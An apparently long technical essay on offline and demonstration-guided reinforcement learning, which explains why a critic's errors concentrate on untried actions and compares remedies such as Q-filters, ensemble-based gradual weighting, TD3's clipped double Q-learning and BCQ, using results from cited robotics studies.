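All of these learners kept practising, so the study doesn't test what happens on fixed data. The concurrent experiment is more informative, because both of its agents had the same kind of network and trained on the same data for the same length of time. If long training on those data had been enough to ruin a network, the demonstrator should have failed too. Loss of plasticity could still have made things worse for the learner once its values began to diverge, because its network then had to fit rapidly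 changing targets.

Simple overfitting is also a poor explanation for the SAC experiment, in which more expert data did not help. But Kumar and colleagues did not compare the critic's errors on training data and fresh data, so they can't rule out the kind of overfitting that Nauman and colleagues measured. The most defensible reading is that the difference between the demonstrator and the learner can't be explained without errors on untried actions, and that the condition of the network affects how far those errors grow.

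### How far the 2019 results still apply

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC, a standard algorithm, as prone to overestimating untried actions when it trains on fixed data. It adds that SAC-N, which replaces SAC's estimate with the lowest from N critics, often needs many critics to perform stably. These statements describe known weaknesses and do not come from repeating the 2019 tests with current algorithms.

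Changes in network design may have made the most extreme failures less common. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that layer normalisation keeps a critic's values within a limit set by the size of its weights, even for actions outside the dataset. Yue and colleagues saw stable values with layer normalisation on fixed data, which fits this explanation. The default DDPG networks in the 2019 tests had no such limit, so their runaway values are a poor guide to the size of errors in a critic with layer normalisation.

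Limiting the critic's values does not ensure that it ranks actions correctly. On standard robot datasets, layer normalisation barely changed how extreme the critic's highest-rated actions were. A learner with stable, plausible values may still prefer an action far from anything its demonstrator did.

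## Why the mistakes gather on untried actions

When a critic wrongly ranks another action above the demonstrated one, that action tends to be one that rarely appears in the data. Changes in network design can limit the size of the critic's errors, but training still has no results to correct its estimates for unrecorded actions, as it does for recorded ones.

Training tends to correct the critic's estimates for recorded actions, whether they are too high or too low, although bootstrapping makes the correction imperfect. It can also change the estimates for untried actions, because they depend on the same weights, but nothing makes those estimates move towards the true values.

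The critic's errors should therefore be spread more widely for untried actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) predicts substantially larger uncertainty there, and An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, measured a close proxy, the disagreement among critics. They trained ten critics together on recordings of a mediocre policy for a simulated running robot. The ten estimates differed more for random actions than for actions from the policy that had collected the data. Training pulls all ten critics towards a target at each recorded action, but does not force their estimates to agree elsewhere.

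Suppose the critics agree about a recorded action but have different slopes there. At a short distance k from that action, An and colleagues' approximation gives

variance of the estimates ≈ k² × variance of the slopes in that direction

So the estimates spread twice as widely at twice the distance. Longer training doesn't necessarily narrow the spread. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that it levelled off for recorded actions but kept growing for a very long time for random ones.

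These experiments measured how much the critics disagreed. Wide disagreement means that some of them have large errors, but critics can also agree and all be wrong in the same way.

### One overestimate is enough

Wide errors include underestimates as well as overestimates, but the learner acts only on the highest estimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much this can cost. For a choice between actions in one state, it amounts to

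loss ≤ (best true value − highest estimate) + largest overestimate

In the earlier straight-line example, the critic rates an untried action at 17 although it is worth only 2, while the demonstrated action is worth 9. If the demonstrated action is the best one and 15 is the largest overestimate, the limit is 9 − 17 + 15 = 7, which equals the learner's loss from choosing the untried action, 9 − 2.

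The bracketed term is positive only if every estimate is below the best true value. If the critic values the best action correctly, the term can't be positive, however badly the critic underrates the other actions. The last term becomes large if the critic greatly overrates even one action. Buckman and colleagues explain that expert demonstrations can keep the bracketed term small by making the estimate of one good action reliable. But the demonstrations do little to reduce the last term, because they provide hardly any evidence about the other actions.

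Some overestimates are harmless too. Fakoor and colleagues point out that the learner's behaviour doesn't change if an overrated action still scores well below a demonstrated one. Errors matter only when they are large enough to reverse the ranking, which is more common where errors vary widely.

Underestimating an untried action can also hurt performance, because that action may have been better than the demonstrated one. The learner then copies the demonstrator and never tries the alternative, so an engineer who looks for mistakes in the learner's departures from the demonstrations won't find this one.

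### What an expert leaves out

An Atari player has up to 18 moves to choose from. A demonstrator that always makes the same move in a given situation leaves 17 of them untried there, even if the situation comes up a thousand times in the data. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) explain that such actions have "no data to ground them to realistic values". If their algorithm, DQfD, trained on the demonstrations with Q-learning alone, it would update towards the highest of these ungrounded values and spread them through the network. They added the term that favours demonstrated actions to prevent this.

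An expert also makes few mistakes for the critic to learn from. Kumar and colleagues write that TD3 can't handle optimal data because it "does not illustrate mistakes". The critic can learn that a grip has a low value if the recordings show it dropping a block, but if they show only successful grips, its values for other grips are guesses. This helps explain why TD3 could do well on random data and fail on expert data.

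The expected overestimation shrinks as the data cover more of the possible actions, according to *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024). The paper proposes to improve coverage without new data by valuing the parts of an action separately. If each of the gripper's four numbers has ten settings, there are 10,000 combinations but only 40 individual settings, and a modest set of demonstrations could include most of the 40. However, closing the fingers is useful only when the gripper is in the right place, so a critic that adds up the values of the parts may misjudge the value of the combination.

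More recordings of the same expert don't fill the gaps left by actions the expert rarely or never tries. Buckman and colleagues give an example with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. The first returns 1 in 99% of trials, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The others return 1 in 1% of trials, and the data contain one trial of each. On average, about ten of those 999 actions will have returned 1 in their only trial, which gives them a perfect record.

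A learner that picks the highest average will almost always choose one of these ten or so actions, which will then pay off only 1% of the time. The chance that no such action exists is less than 1 in 20,000. Recording the first action another million times would make no practical difference. The example uses no neural network or bootstrapping, so this kind of mistake requires neither.

### Equally bad alternatives with unequal errors

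This invented example separates the effect of wider errors from that of worse actions. The demonstrated action is worth 10, and the critic estimates it exactly. Two alternatives are each worth 9. One is familiar because an earlier demonstrator often took it, and the critic's error for it has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other is untried, and the critic's error for it has a standard deviation of 2. Both errors are normal with mean 0, so the critic is right on average about both.

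An alternative looks better than the demonstrated action if its error exceeds 1. For the familiar alternative, that is two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. For the untried one it is only half a standard deviation, which has a probability of 31%. If the learner compares each alternative with the demonstrated action equally often, the share of wrongful overrides that fall on the untried one is

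30.9 / (30.9 + 2.3) = 93%

If both alternatives compete at once and their errors are independent, the share is about 95%.

The critic's errors are only four times as wide for the untried alternative as for the familiar one, but the untried alternative wrongly looks better than the demonstrated action almost 14 times as often. When it does, its predicted lead averages 1.28, compared with 0.19 for the familiar alternative. A large predicted advantage can therefore mean that the critic had little data on that action.

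### How often an override is right

If all the alternatives were worse than the demonstrated action, the learner would have no reason to consider them. Suppose instead that 10% are better by 1 and 90% are worse by 1. The 10% figure is only illustrative, but Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones.

The table shows the average results when the learner compares 1,000 such alternatives with the demonstrated action, one at a time. The critic again estimates the demonstrated action's value exactly.

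| Standard deviation of the error | Correct overrides | Wrongful overrides | Wrongful deferences | Share of overrides that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (familiar) | 98 | 20 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 (untried) | 69 | 278 | 31 | 80% |

The learner applies the same rule to familiar and untried actions. Compared with always copying the demonstrator, following the critic gains about 0.08 per decision when the alternatives are familiar but loses about 0.21 when they are untried.

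The critic's estimates of untried actions contain some information, since the learner accepts 69% of the better alternatives and 31% of the worse ones. But there are nine times as many worse alternatives, so they make up most of what it accepts. If the errors were even wider, the share of accepted alternatives that are worse would approach 90%, the share the learner would get by choosing at random.

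The wrongful share also depends on how good the demonstrator is. If half of the untried alternatives were better than the demonstrated action, only 31% of the overrides that chose them would be wrongful. Most of these overrides would be right once more than about 31% of the alternatives were better. A learner with a poor demonstrator therefore risks less by trusting its critic.

### Why trying an action repairs its estimate

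Fakoor and colleagues note that if a learner can practise, it is likely to next explore the actions it wildly overrates. Practice therefore gives it data about the errors that affect its choices.

Suppose the results of trying the untried action have a standard deviation of 2, and the learner averages them. After 16 trials, the average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the chance that this action looks better than the demonstrated one falls from 31% to 2.3%, the same as for the familiar alternative. In practice the learner may stop earlier, because it has no reason to keep trying the action once the average falls below 10.

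Practice doesn't correct underestimates in the same way. The learner avoids an action it underrates, so it collects no new results and may never discover that the action was better. Designers can counter this with deliberate optimism. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) adds a bonus to each action's estimate:

C / (N + 1)ᴹ

Here N is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state, and the designer chooses C and M. If M is 2, the bonus is C for an untried action, a quarter of C after one trial, and a ninth of C after two. The bonus makes the learner more likely to overrate an action than to underrate it, which is useful because trying the action will correct an overestimate.

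Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much reward the learner loses by trying an action. In the example where 10% of alternatives are better by 1, trying ten of them once loses about 8, since nine trials lose 1 each and one gains 1. If a single trial is enough to reveal an action's value, the learner then gains 1 on every later visit to that state. Ignoring discounting, it makes up the loss after eight visits.

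With fixed data, the learner loses reward every time it takes an overrated action and can't learn from the result. An and colleagues describe how methods that learn by trying actions encourage exploration by adding the standard deviation of several critics' estimates to their average. With fixed data, it makes more sense to subtract the standard deviation.

A learner that is allowed to practise may face almost the same problem if a single trial can be disastrous. Suppose one alternative in a hundred also breaks the robot arm, for a loss of 1,000. Trying ten alternatives then adds an expected loss of 100, and recovering the total takes about 108 visits instead of eight. An and colleagues mention that exploratory actions can do critical damage in autonomous driving and healthcare. Hester and colleagues wanted their learner to perform well from its first interaction because its actions in a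 real system have real consequences.

A correction may also be temporary. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that extrapolation error can occur even with enough data, because a network can lose what it learned earlier as it trains on something else (catastrophic forgetting).

### When the mistakes fall elsewhere

A low starting value can keep the learner from preferring an untried action. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, no action is worth less than 0. If the table of values starts at 0, every untried action has the lowest possible value, so the learner will prefer any recorded action that led to success.

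The lifting arm's rewards are never positive, so starting the critic's values at 0 isn't cautious, but adding a constant to every reward can make it cautious. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats this as equivalent to changing the critic's starting values. If we add 1 to each of the arm's rewards and the task never ends, every true value rises by 50. The demonstrated action's value goes from −16.6 to 33.4, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. But an untried action that starts at 0 now looks worse than the demonstrated one, so the learner defers to the demonstrator, and any mistakes it makes about untried actions are wrongful deferences.

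This protection is less reliable with a neural network. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* points out that we can't know how a network's values for unseen actions will compare with its values for those it was trained on. The paper raises this as a problem for high starting values, but it applies to low ones too. A critic that starts near zero everywhere may still end up rating an untried action above every recorded one.

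An action that the demonstrator took once can be more misleading than one it never took. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always pays 0.5, while each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. The learner rates each action by its average payoff in the data and gives missing actions a value of 0. It therefore never prefers a missing action to the best one, but it does prefer an action that was taken once and happened to pay 1.

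However, an action recorded only once has a 25% chance of looking perfect. With ten such actions in the data, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 94%. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a problem where this rule loses nearly 0.3 on average, even though the best action is expected to make up more than 90% of the data. Low starting values therefore don't protect against actions with almost no examples.

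A critic can also be right about actions it has never seen. An and colleagues argue that a learner shouldn't avoid untried actions whose values it can predict with confidence. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports a test that classified a learned policy's actions in 10,000 recorded states as familiar, untried and beneficial, or untried and detrimental. The critic gave the detrimental actions persistently low values, so it would rarely rank them above a good demonstrated action. But these values are the critic's own estimates, so they can't confirm that the test classified the actions correctly.

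Both calculations above assumed that the critic values the demonstrated action exactly. If it underrates that action by 1, equal to the true gap, each of the two worse alternatives looks better half the time, and the untried one's share of the wrongful overrides falls from 93% to 50%. If the critic underrates the demonstrated action by 2, the familiar alternative looks better 98% of the time and the untried one only 69%, so most of the mistakes fall on the familiar action. A few unlucky recordings could cause such an underestimate, as could errors that bootstrapping carries back from later states.

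Where the mistakes gather also depends on how many alternatives are familiar and how many are untried. If the learner estimated the demonstrated action's value exactly and compared it with each alternative equally often, about 14 familiar alternatives would produce as many wrongful overrides as one untried alternative. Data from a consistent expert contains few familiar alternatives, but data from a varied group of demonstrators may contain many.

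No theorem covers all these cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that serious failures exist, and Buckman and colleagues bound the possible loss, but neither result establishes what share of wrongful overrides must fall on untried actions. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) says only that the highest estimate often belongs to an action outside the data. Wrongful overrides strongly tend to fall on untried actions when the critic values the demonstrated action fairly accurately, its errors are much wider for untried actions, most of those actions are worse than the demonstrated one, and testing them is impractical.

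## Overrides in systems that compare their own action with the demonstrator's

Most of the experiments described so far measured how a critic's errors affect a learner's returns or value estimates. Researchers can study overrides more directly in learners with a Q-filter. They can remove the filter, or replace it with another rule for deciding when to copy the demonstrator, and see whether the learner does better or worse.

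### Stacking blocks with and without the filter

Nair and colleagues ran this test on their block-stacking tasks. One version of the learner applied the imitation penalty to every demonstrated step, whatever the critic's ratings, as it would if the filter kept every demonstration. Another had no imitation penalty, as if the filter had rejected every demonstration, although the critic still trained on them.

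With three blocks and a reward only for a finished stack, the learner was slower without the filter and took about twice as long to learn without the imitation penalty. With four or more blocks, the filter gave mixed results, but the versions without an imitation penalty never succeeded. In the four-block task, the learner without the penalty placed one block and then stopped, because another attempt could knock over a block already in place.

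In these tasks, rejecting every demonstration did much more harm than accepting every one, partly because the demonstrations were good. Nair and colleagues had thrown away the recordings in which the person knocked the tower over, which were more than half of the total.

They suggest that the filter mattered less in the longer tasks because the reward rose with each block placed, so the learner depended less on the demonstrations and bad ones did less damage. But they trained each version only twice each on the four- and five-block tasks and once on the six-block task, so the mixed results could also be due to chance.

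In another test, Nair and colleagues first trained an actor to copy the demonstrations, then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic was still untrained, and its updates destroyed the actor's skill in the first round of training. The best success rates were 65% with two blocks and 1% with three, the same as copying alone achieved. Training the critic on stored data beforehand didn't help, because the critic also needed data from the actor's own attempts. We would expect this from extrapolation error, but Nair and colleagues did not report the critic's estimates for the actions involved.

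### A filter that scored below plain TD3

The most unfavourable result for the Q-filter comes from *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Its method, TD3fG, first trains a generator network to copy 100 demonstrations. The generator then acts as the demonstrator, suggesting an action in every state the learner reaches, including states that don't appear in the demonstrations.

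TD3fG pulls the actor towards these suggestions on a fixed schedule. Over training, the weight on imitation falls linearly from 1 to 0, while the weight on the critic's score rises from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues compared this schedule with a Q-filter, which applies this pull only where the critic rates the generator's action above the actor's.

The comparison covers three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies. The table also lists the demonstrations' average scores and TD3's scores without demonstrations.

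| Task | Average demonstration | TD3 without demonstrations | Q-filter | Gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,636 | 2,376 | 1,810 | 4,704 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,946 | 5,102 | 1,631 | 7,602 |
| Walker2d | 2,872 | 2,319 | 3,156 | 4,065 |

The schedule beat the filter in all three tasks. Its scores varied between experiments (it reached 5,023 on Ant and 7,903 on HalfCheetah in the paper's main comparison), but this variation was much smaller than its lead over the filter.

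Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The critic may have misjudged actions early in training and so weakened the generator's guidance, or the filter may have done badly because it switches imitation on and off abruptly. Their experiment can't separate these because the schedule, unlike the filter, sets the amount of imitation without using the critic's ratings and also changes it gradually. One could separate them with a schedule that keeps imitation fully on until halfway through training and then turns it off all at once. If that did as well as the gradual schedule, abrupt switching would be a poor explanation.

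Something other than wrongful overrides could also explain the filtered learner's low score on HalfCheetah. A filter that rejected every suggestion would have left the learner with roughly ordinary TD3, which scored 5,102. The filtered learner scored only 1,631, so rejecting too many suggestions can't explain the result by itself if the two set-ups were otherwise alike. Its score is close to the demonstrations' average of 1,946, as might be expected if it copied a mediocre demonstrator too often. Repeated switching could also have disrupted its training.

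Wrongful overrides are more plausible in Ant, where the demonstrator was much better than the filtered learner. A learner that scores below its demonstrator must take some worse actions, by the identity in the earlier section on recorded demonstrations. But we don't know whether it took them because the filter rejected better ones. The generator is an imperfect copy of the demonstrator, and its suggestion is a guess in states that the recordings don't cover, so the critic may have been right to reject it.

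### Better estimates or gradual imitation

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, come closer to separating the two explanations. They tested the standard Q-filter, a filter that compares Q-values averaged over ten critics, and a ten-critic method that weights each demonstration by the estimated probability that the demonstrated action has a higher Q-value than the learner's. With this weighting, a doubtful comparison weakens imitation but doesn't end it.

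The table shows average results over five runs. The first two rows are success rates, and the others are scores after 200,000 steps.

| Task | Standard Q-filter | Q-filter with ten critics | Gradual weights with ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a block | 61% | 69% | 83% |
| Stack two blocks | 5% | 14% | 84% |
| Ant | 2,478 | 5,862 | 5,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 7,188 | 8,060 |
| Walker2d | 1,485 | 3,576 | 3,351 |

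In the stacking task, averaging ten critics helped only a little, while gradual weights raised the success rate from 14% to 84%. In the pick-and-place task, gradual weights with only two critics reached 78%, which was 17 percentage points higher than the filter with two critics. Adding more critics to the filter gained 8 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gradual weighting is the main source of the improvement.

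The results were different on the three walking and running robots, the same ones Liu and colleagues used. On Ant and Walker2d, the filter with ten critics did slightly better than the gradual weights, even though it still made all-or-nothing decisions. Most of the improvement on HalfCheetah also came with the extra critics.

Extra critics can improve a learner even without the filter, but they helped more with it. Without demonstrations, replacing TD3 with a ten-critic version raised scores by 1,468 points on Ant, 47 on HalfCheetah and 473 on Walker2d. With the filter, the gains were 3,384, 2,517 and 2,091. This suggests that better estimates also improved decisions about when to imitate, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

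Early critic errors are therefore a plausible explanation for the results of Liu and colleagues, but these experiments are inconclusive. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the standard filter did better than TD3 without demonstrations on Ant and HalfCheetah and worse on Walker2d. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on all three. The two studies used different demonstrations, and only Zhu and colleagues applied the filter directly to the recorded actions.

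Gradual weighting can also fail when there are few critics. Another version by Zhu and colleagues bases the weight on how much higher the critics rate the demonstrated action than the learner's, relative to the spread of their ratings. With ten critics it did best in the pick-and-place task, at 89%. With two critics it fell to 15%, because two ratings give a very poor measure of the spread.

### Why switching imitation off matters so much

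A small error in the comparison can have a large effect because the imitation term is strong while it is on. In the loss that Nair and colleagues use, the critic's score has a weight of 0.001 and the average squared distance from the demonstrated actions has a weight of 1. Take one demonstrated state on its own, and suppose the critic's rating rises by 10 for each unit that the actor moves away from the demonstrated action. With a constant penalty, the two forces balance when

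0.001 × 10 = 2 × distance

so the actor settles only 0.005 units from the demonstrated action. If the filter drops the demonstration, nothing in that state holds the actor back. (A real network is less free than this, because it uses the same weights in other states where imitation may still be on.)

When the two ratings are close, noise can turn the term on in one update and off in the next. Suppose the filter keeps a demonstration with probability p, and its pull on the actor has size g. The pull is then g some of the time and 0 the rest, with an average of pg and a variance of

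p(1 − p)g²

This is largest when p is 0.5. A gradual weight of p gives the same average pull without this extra variance.

Zhu and colleagues base a proof on this idea. They also measured lower variance in the actor's updates with gradual weights in a task where a robot arm pushes a block. The proof treats the filter's decision as random even when the critics' estimates are fixed. A real filter always makes the same decision from the same estimates, so the proof is only a model of how the filter behaves as the estimates change. The variance of the updates also doesn't measure how many of the filter's decisions were wrong.

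### Comparisons that the critics can't settle

The weights provide some evidence about this. A weight of 0.5 means that the difference between the critics' average ratings of the two actions is small relative to how much the critics disagree. In one pick-and-place experiment, most weights stayed near 0.5 until about a million steps of practice, then began to separate. Most eventually approached zero, which was correct because nearly all the demonstrations were random.

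During that first stage, a filter would have had to accept or reject each demonstration based on a difference the critics couldn't reliably detect. If the critics' uncertainty were accurate, about half of the filter's decisions would have been wrong. For a weight of p, the chance of a wrong decision would be the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a weight of 0.9 would imply one mistake in ten. Zhu and colleagues do not report this error rate, and it would be an estimate rather than a count, because ten critics can agree and still be wrong.

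Comparisons can also be close because the two actions' true values are close. The demonstrated action's value depends on what happens when the actor takes over afterwards, and an actor early in training will usually fail from there.

The lifting arm's rewards show the size of this effect. Reaching the target after 20 steps is worth −16.6 and never reaching it is worth −50, a difference of 33.4. If the demonstrated action raises a beginner's chance of success by one percentage point, its value is only 0.33 higher. If the critic's errors on the two actions are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the filter would then reject the demonstration 41% of the time. With the same errors, it would reject a demonstration that raised the chance of success by ten points less than 1% of the time.

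The beginner needs to copy a long sequence of expert actions before any one of them helps. This may partly explain why the standard filter reached only 5% in the two-block task, even though the demonstrator had succeeded every time. Some rejections there may not have been wrongful overrides by the definition used here, because the critic could have correctly estimated that one expert action would not help a learner that couldn't yet do the rest.

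Zhu and colleagues also disturbed the critic by changing 10% of the failure rewards in the pushing task into success rewards. The standard Q-filter then failed to learn, but both versions of gradual weighting still learned. The demonstrations had not changed, so the damage must have come through the learned values. Some of it may have bypassed the filter, because the actor also learns directly from the critic's score.

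### When the demonstrations are bad

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep demonstrations it should reject. In the experiment with mostly random demonstrations, only one of the 100 came from an expert, and the overall success rate was 6%. The standard Q-filter did worse than TD3 without demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues say it amplified the misleading examples instead of removing them.

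An unskilled actor's actions are often about as poor as a random demonstrator's, so a noisy critic will keep many of the random ones. The actor then wrongly defers to the demonstrator and explores more slowly. If the random actions are spread evenly around zero, an actor trained to stay close to all of them will move very little.

In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) found a case where the filter was necessary. They trained robots to control the stiffness of their grip when handling fragile objects. The 25 demonstrations completed the task without regard for force, for example by closing the gripper all the way, so a robot that copied them would break the object. In a simulated pick-and-place task, learners that imitated without the filter kept breaking the object during training, while those that used the filter learned to handle it safely.

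These overrides were easier to get right than those in the stacking tasks because the robot could keep practising and the reward penalised force, which the demonstrator had ignored. A crushing grip therefore scored worse as soon as the robot tried it.

Learning was still unstable with the filter. Kim and colleagues therefore let the robot imitate its own past experience once it succeeded in 65% of attempts, and its success rate was then higher on average and varied less. They argue that overestimated Q-values make small differences between actions hard to judge, and that the filter's all-or-nothing decisions make the actor's updates swing back and forth. They did not test these causes separately.

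### How many demonstrations a filter rejects

None of these studies counts how many of the filter's rejections were mistaken. The nearest thing to a count of rejections comes from Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*. They trained a simulated arm to push blocks, using 120 demonstrations by a person with a gamepad, and compared the usual Q-filter with a more tolerant one. The tolerant filter keeps a demonstration if

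Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε|Q(s, π(s))|

where a is the demonstrated action, π(s) is the actor's, and ε is 0.02. If the critic rates the actor's action at 10, for example, the filter keeps any demonstrated action that it rates above 9.8.

Rigter and colleagues report that the strict filter (ε = 0) slowed learning because it rejected most of the demonstration data, but they don't give an exact share. The stored demonstrations all came from successful episodes, so the rejections did harm overall, though some rejected actions may still have been worse than the actor's.

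Even this small tolerance helped, which suggests that the critic rated many of the rejected actions almost as highly as the actor's. We would expect this from an actor that imitates well, because its action tends to be just past the demonstrated one, on the higher-rated side, as in the earlier straight-line example. Frequent rejections therefore don't imply that many of the decisions were harmful.

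### Mistaken overrides of a whole episode

The same study allows an actual count for a coarser decision. Before each episode, the system chooses whether the person or the robot will control it. A human episode costs 1, for the person's time, and a robot failure costs 5, for the time needed to recover the robot. The system doesn't use the critic for this choice. It predicts the robot's chance of success, p, from the results of recent episodes in similar states, along with the standard deviation of that prediction, σ. The robot takes control if

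p + ασ ≥ 0.8

Here α sets how optimistic the system is. If α is 1, p is 0.5 and σ is 0.35, the robot takes control even though its expected cost is 2.5, compared with 1 for the person. The optimism is deliberate because the robot learns from the attempt.

Rigter and colleagues assume that the person always succeeds, so the person would have completed every episode that the robot failed. They report average costs and the number of human episodes, which let us calculate the number of failures. For example, with α at 0.5 in the block-pushing task, the total cost was 790 and the person controlled 376 episodes. The remaining cost of 414 corresponds to about 83 failures.

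| Task | α | Episodes controlled by the person | Episodes controlled by the robot | Robot failures | Total cost | Cost if the person controlled every episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 0.5 | 376 | 824 | 83 (10%) | 790 | 1,200 |
| Block pushing | 2 | 220 | 980 | 108 (11%) | 758 | 1,200 |
| Simulated navigation | 0.5 | 144 | 256 | 43 (17%) | 358 | 400 |
| Simulated navigation | 2 | 67 | 333 | 74 (22%) | 438 | 400 |

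Letting the robot act can be reasonable even if it then fails, because its expected cost is lower than the person's whenever its chance of success is above 80%. In block pushing, taking control from the person clearly helped. In navigation, the more optimistic system took control more often, failed more often, and had a higher cost than having a person do everything.

On a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door, Rigter and colleagues ran 400 episodes with α at 1. The person controlled 142 of them, and the total cost was 442, which implies that the robot failed in 60 of its 258 episodes, or 23%. The total would have been 400 if the person had controlled every episode. But this was a single run, and the robot kept the skill it had learned, so later episodes might have offset the extra cost.

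## Remedies and the cost of deferring too much

A learner that always deferred to its demonstrator would never make a wrongful override, but it would also miss every action better than the demonstrator's. The remedies in this section all make it harder for an untried action to beat the demonstrated one. Some change the critic's estimates, and others limit which actions the learner can choose. Each can cause wrongful deference, because a rule that blocks bad untried actions also blocks good ones.

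### TD3's lower estimate

TD3 reduces maximization bias with a rule that Fujimoto and colleagues call clipped double Q-learning. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for both:

r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the actor's action in the next state plus a little random noise. The noise keeps the target from depending on a narrow peak in the critics' estimates.

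An older method, Double Q-learning, picks an action with one set of estimates and estimates its value with another. This removes the overestimation bias if the errors in the two sets are independent, but two critics trained together learn from the same stored experience, and each one's estimates enter the other's targets. The second critic therefore sometimes overrates the chosen action even more than the first. If the target uses the lower of the two critics' estimates instead, adding a second critic can't raise it.

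In an earlier example, an untried action worth 9 had a 16% chance of looking better than a demonstrated action worth 10. If the learner used the lower of two critics' independent estimates, that chance would fall to 2.5%, because both estimates would have to be too high by more than 1. With ten untried actions, the chance of a wrongful override would fall from 82% to 23%. But if the two critics always made the same error, the chances would stay at 16% and 82%.

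Two critics can easily share an extrapolation error, since the second adds no data about the distant action. If both fit the same straight line through the demonstrated actions, both will rate the distant action at 17, so the lower estimate is also 17.

TD3 uses the lower of its two critics' estimates only in its targets, and trains its actor using only the first critic. Taking the lower estimate therefore limits the overestimates that spread back from later states, but it doesn't directly stop the actor from preferring an overrated action in the current state.

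The lower of two unbiased estimates is too low on average, by 0.56 if their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The bias grows with the size of the errors, so it tends to be largest for untried actions, including good ones. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, since underestimates rarely spread to other estimates. But a learner that underrates a good action can wrongly defer to its demonstrator.

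When Fujimoto and colleagues changed TD3 so that it no longer took the minimum of its two critics' estimates, its average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d, and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793. TD3 could practise in all of these tests. When it had to learn from the expert recordings in the BEAR experiments without practising, it failed even with its second critic.

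### BCQ: picking from imitated actions

BCQ targets extrapolation error by limiting which actions the critic evaluates. It first trains a generative model, a network that takes a state and produces actions like the recorded ones. At each decision, the model generates ten actions. A second network then adjusts each action by at most a fixed amount, Φ, to raise the critic's estimate. The learner takes the adjusted action with the highest estimate.

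BCQ makes the same kind of choice when it computes targets, but there it uses two critics and a weighted minimum:

r + γ maxᵢ [0.75 × lower estimate of aᵢ + 0.25 × higher estimate of aᵢ]

where a₁ to a₁₀ are the adjusted proposals in the next state. Suppose both critics rate one proposal at 9, while they rate another at 6 and 14. The second has the higher average, 10, but its weighted value is only 8, so BCQ uses the first. Fujimoto and colleagues chose this rule to penalise uncertainty about future states.

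In the straight-line example, the demonstrated actions are 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose the model proposes only those two and Φ is 0.05. BCQ can then choose no action above 0.25, which the critic rates at 9.5. This limit rules out action 1.0, which the critic rates at 17 although it is worth only 2, but it would also rule out action 1.0 if that action were truly worth 20.

In BCQ, the number of proposed actions and Φ, the maximum adjustment to each, determine how much the learner defers to the demonstrator. BCQ imitates the demonstrator if it has one proposal and can't adjust it, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals are unlimited and Φ is as wide as the action range.

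BCQ can miss even a recorded action if the demonstrator rarely took it. Suppose BCQ proposes ten actions, sampled as often as the demonstrator took them. If the demonstrator took the best action 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one proposal contains it. If the demonstrator took it 1% of the time, the chance is about 10%. BCQ probably finds rare actions even less often than this, because it restricts the random inputs to its generative model to avoid unusual outputs.

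### What BCQ guarantees

Fujimoto and colleagues analyze a simpler version of BCQ that stores its values in a table and considers only actions recorded in the same state. They prove that this version finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, and that from any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. The results hold if the environment is deterministic, the demonstrations are stored as complete episodes, and the learning rate and sampling meet the usual conditions.

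A learner can do better than its demonstrators by joining parts of different episodes. Suppose two demonstrations start from the same place and pass through the same state. One reaches that state in 10 steps and takes 30 more to finish, while the other reaches it in 25 steps and takes 12 more. The learner can follow the first 10 steps of one and the last 12 of the other, finishing in 22 steps instead of 40 or 37.

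The guarantee fails if outcomes are random, because a single recorded outcome may have been lucky. In Buckman and colleagues' example with 1,000 actions, the data contain every action, so this rule would exclude none of them, and the learner would still almost always pick a bad action that happened to turn out well.

The neural version has no such guarantee even in a deterministic environment, because its generative model can propose actions that aren't in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, with slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates became unstable in some HalfCheetah runs after 750,000 or more updates. They suspected the generative model had produced unfamiliar actions. The policy still performed well in those runs, which they attributed to BCQ's imitation component.

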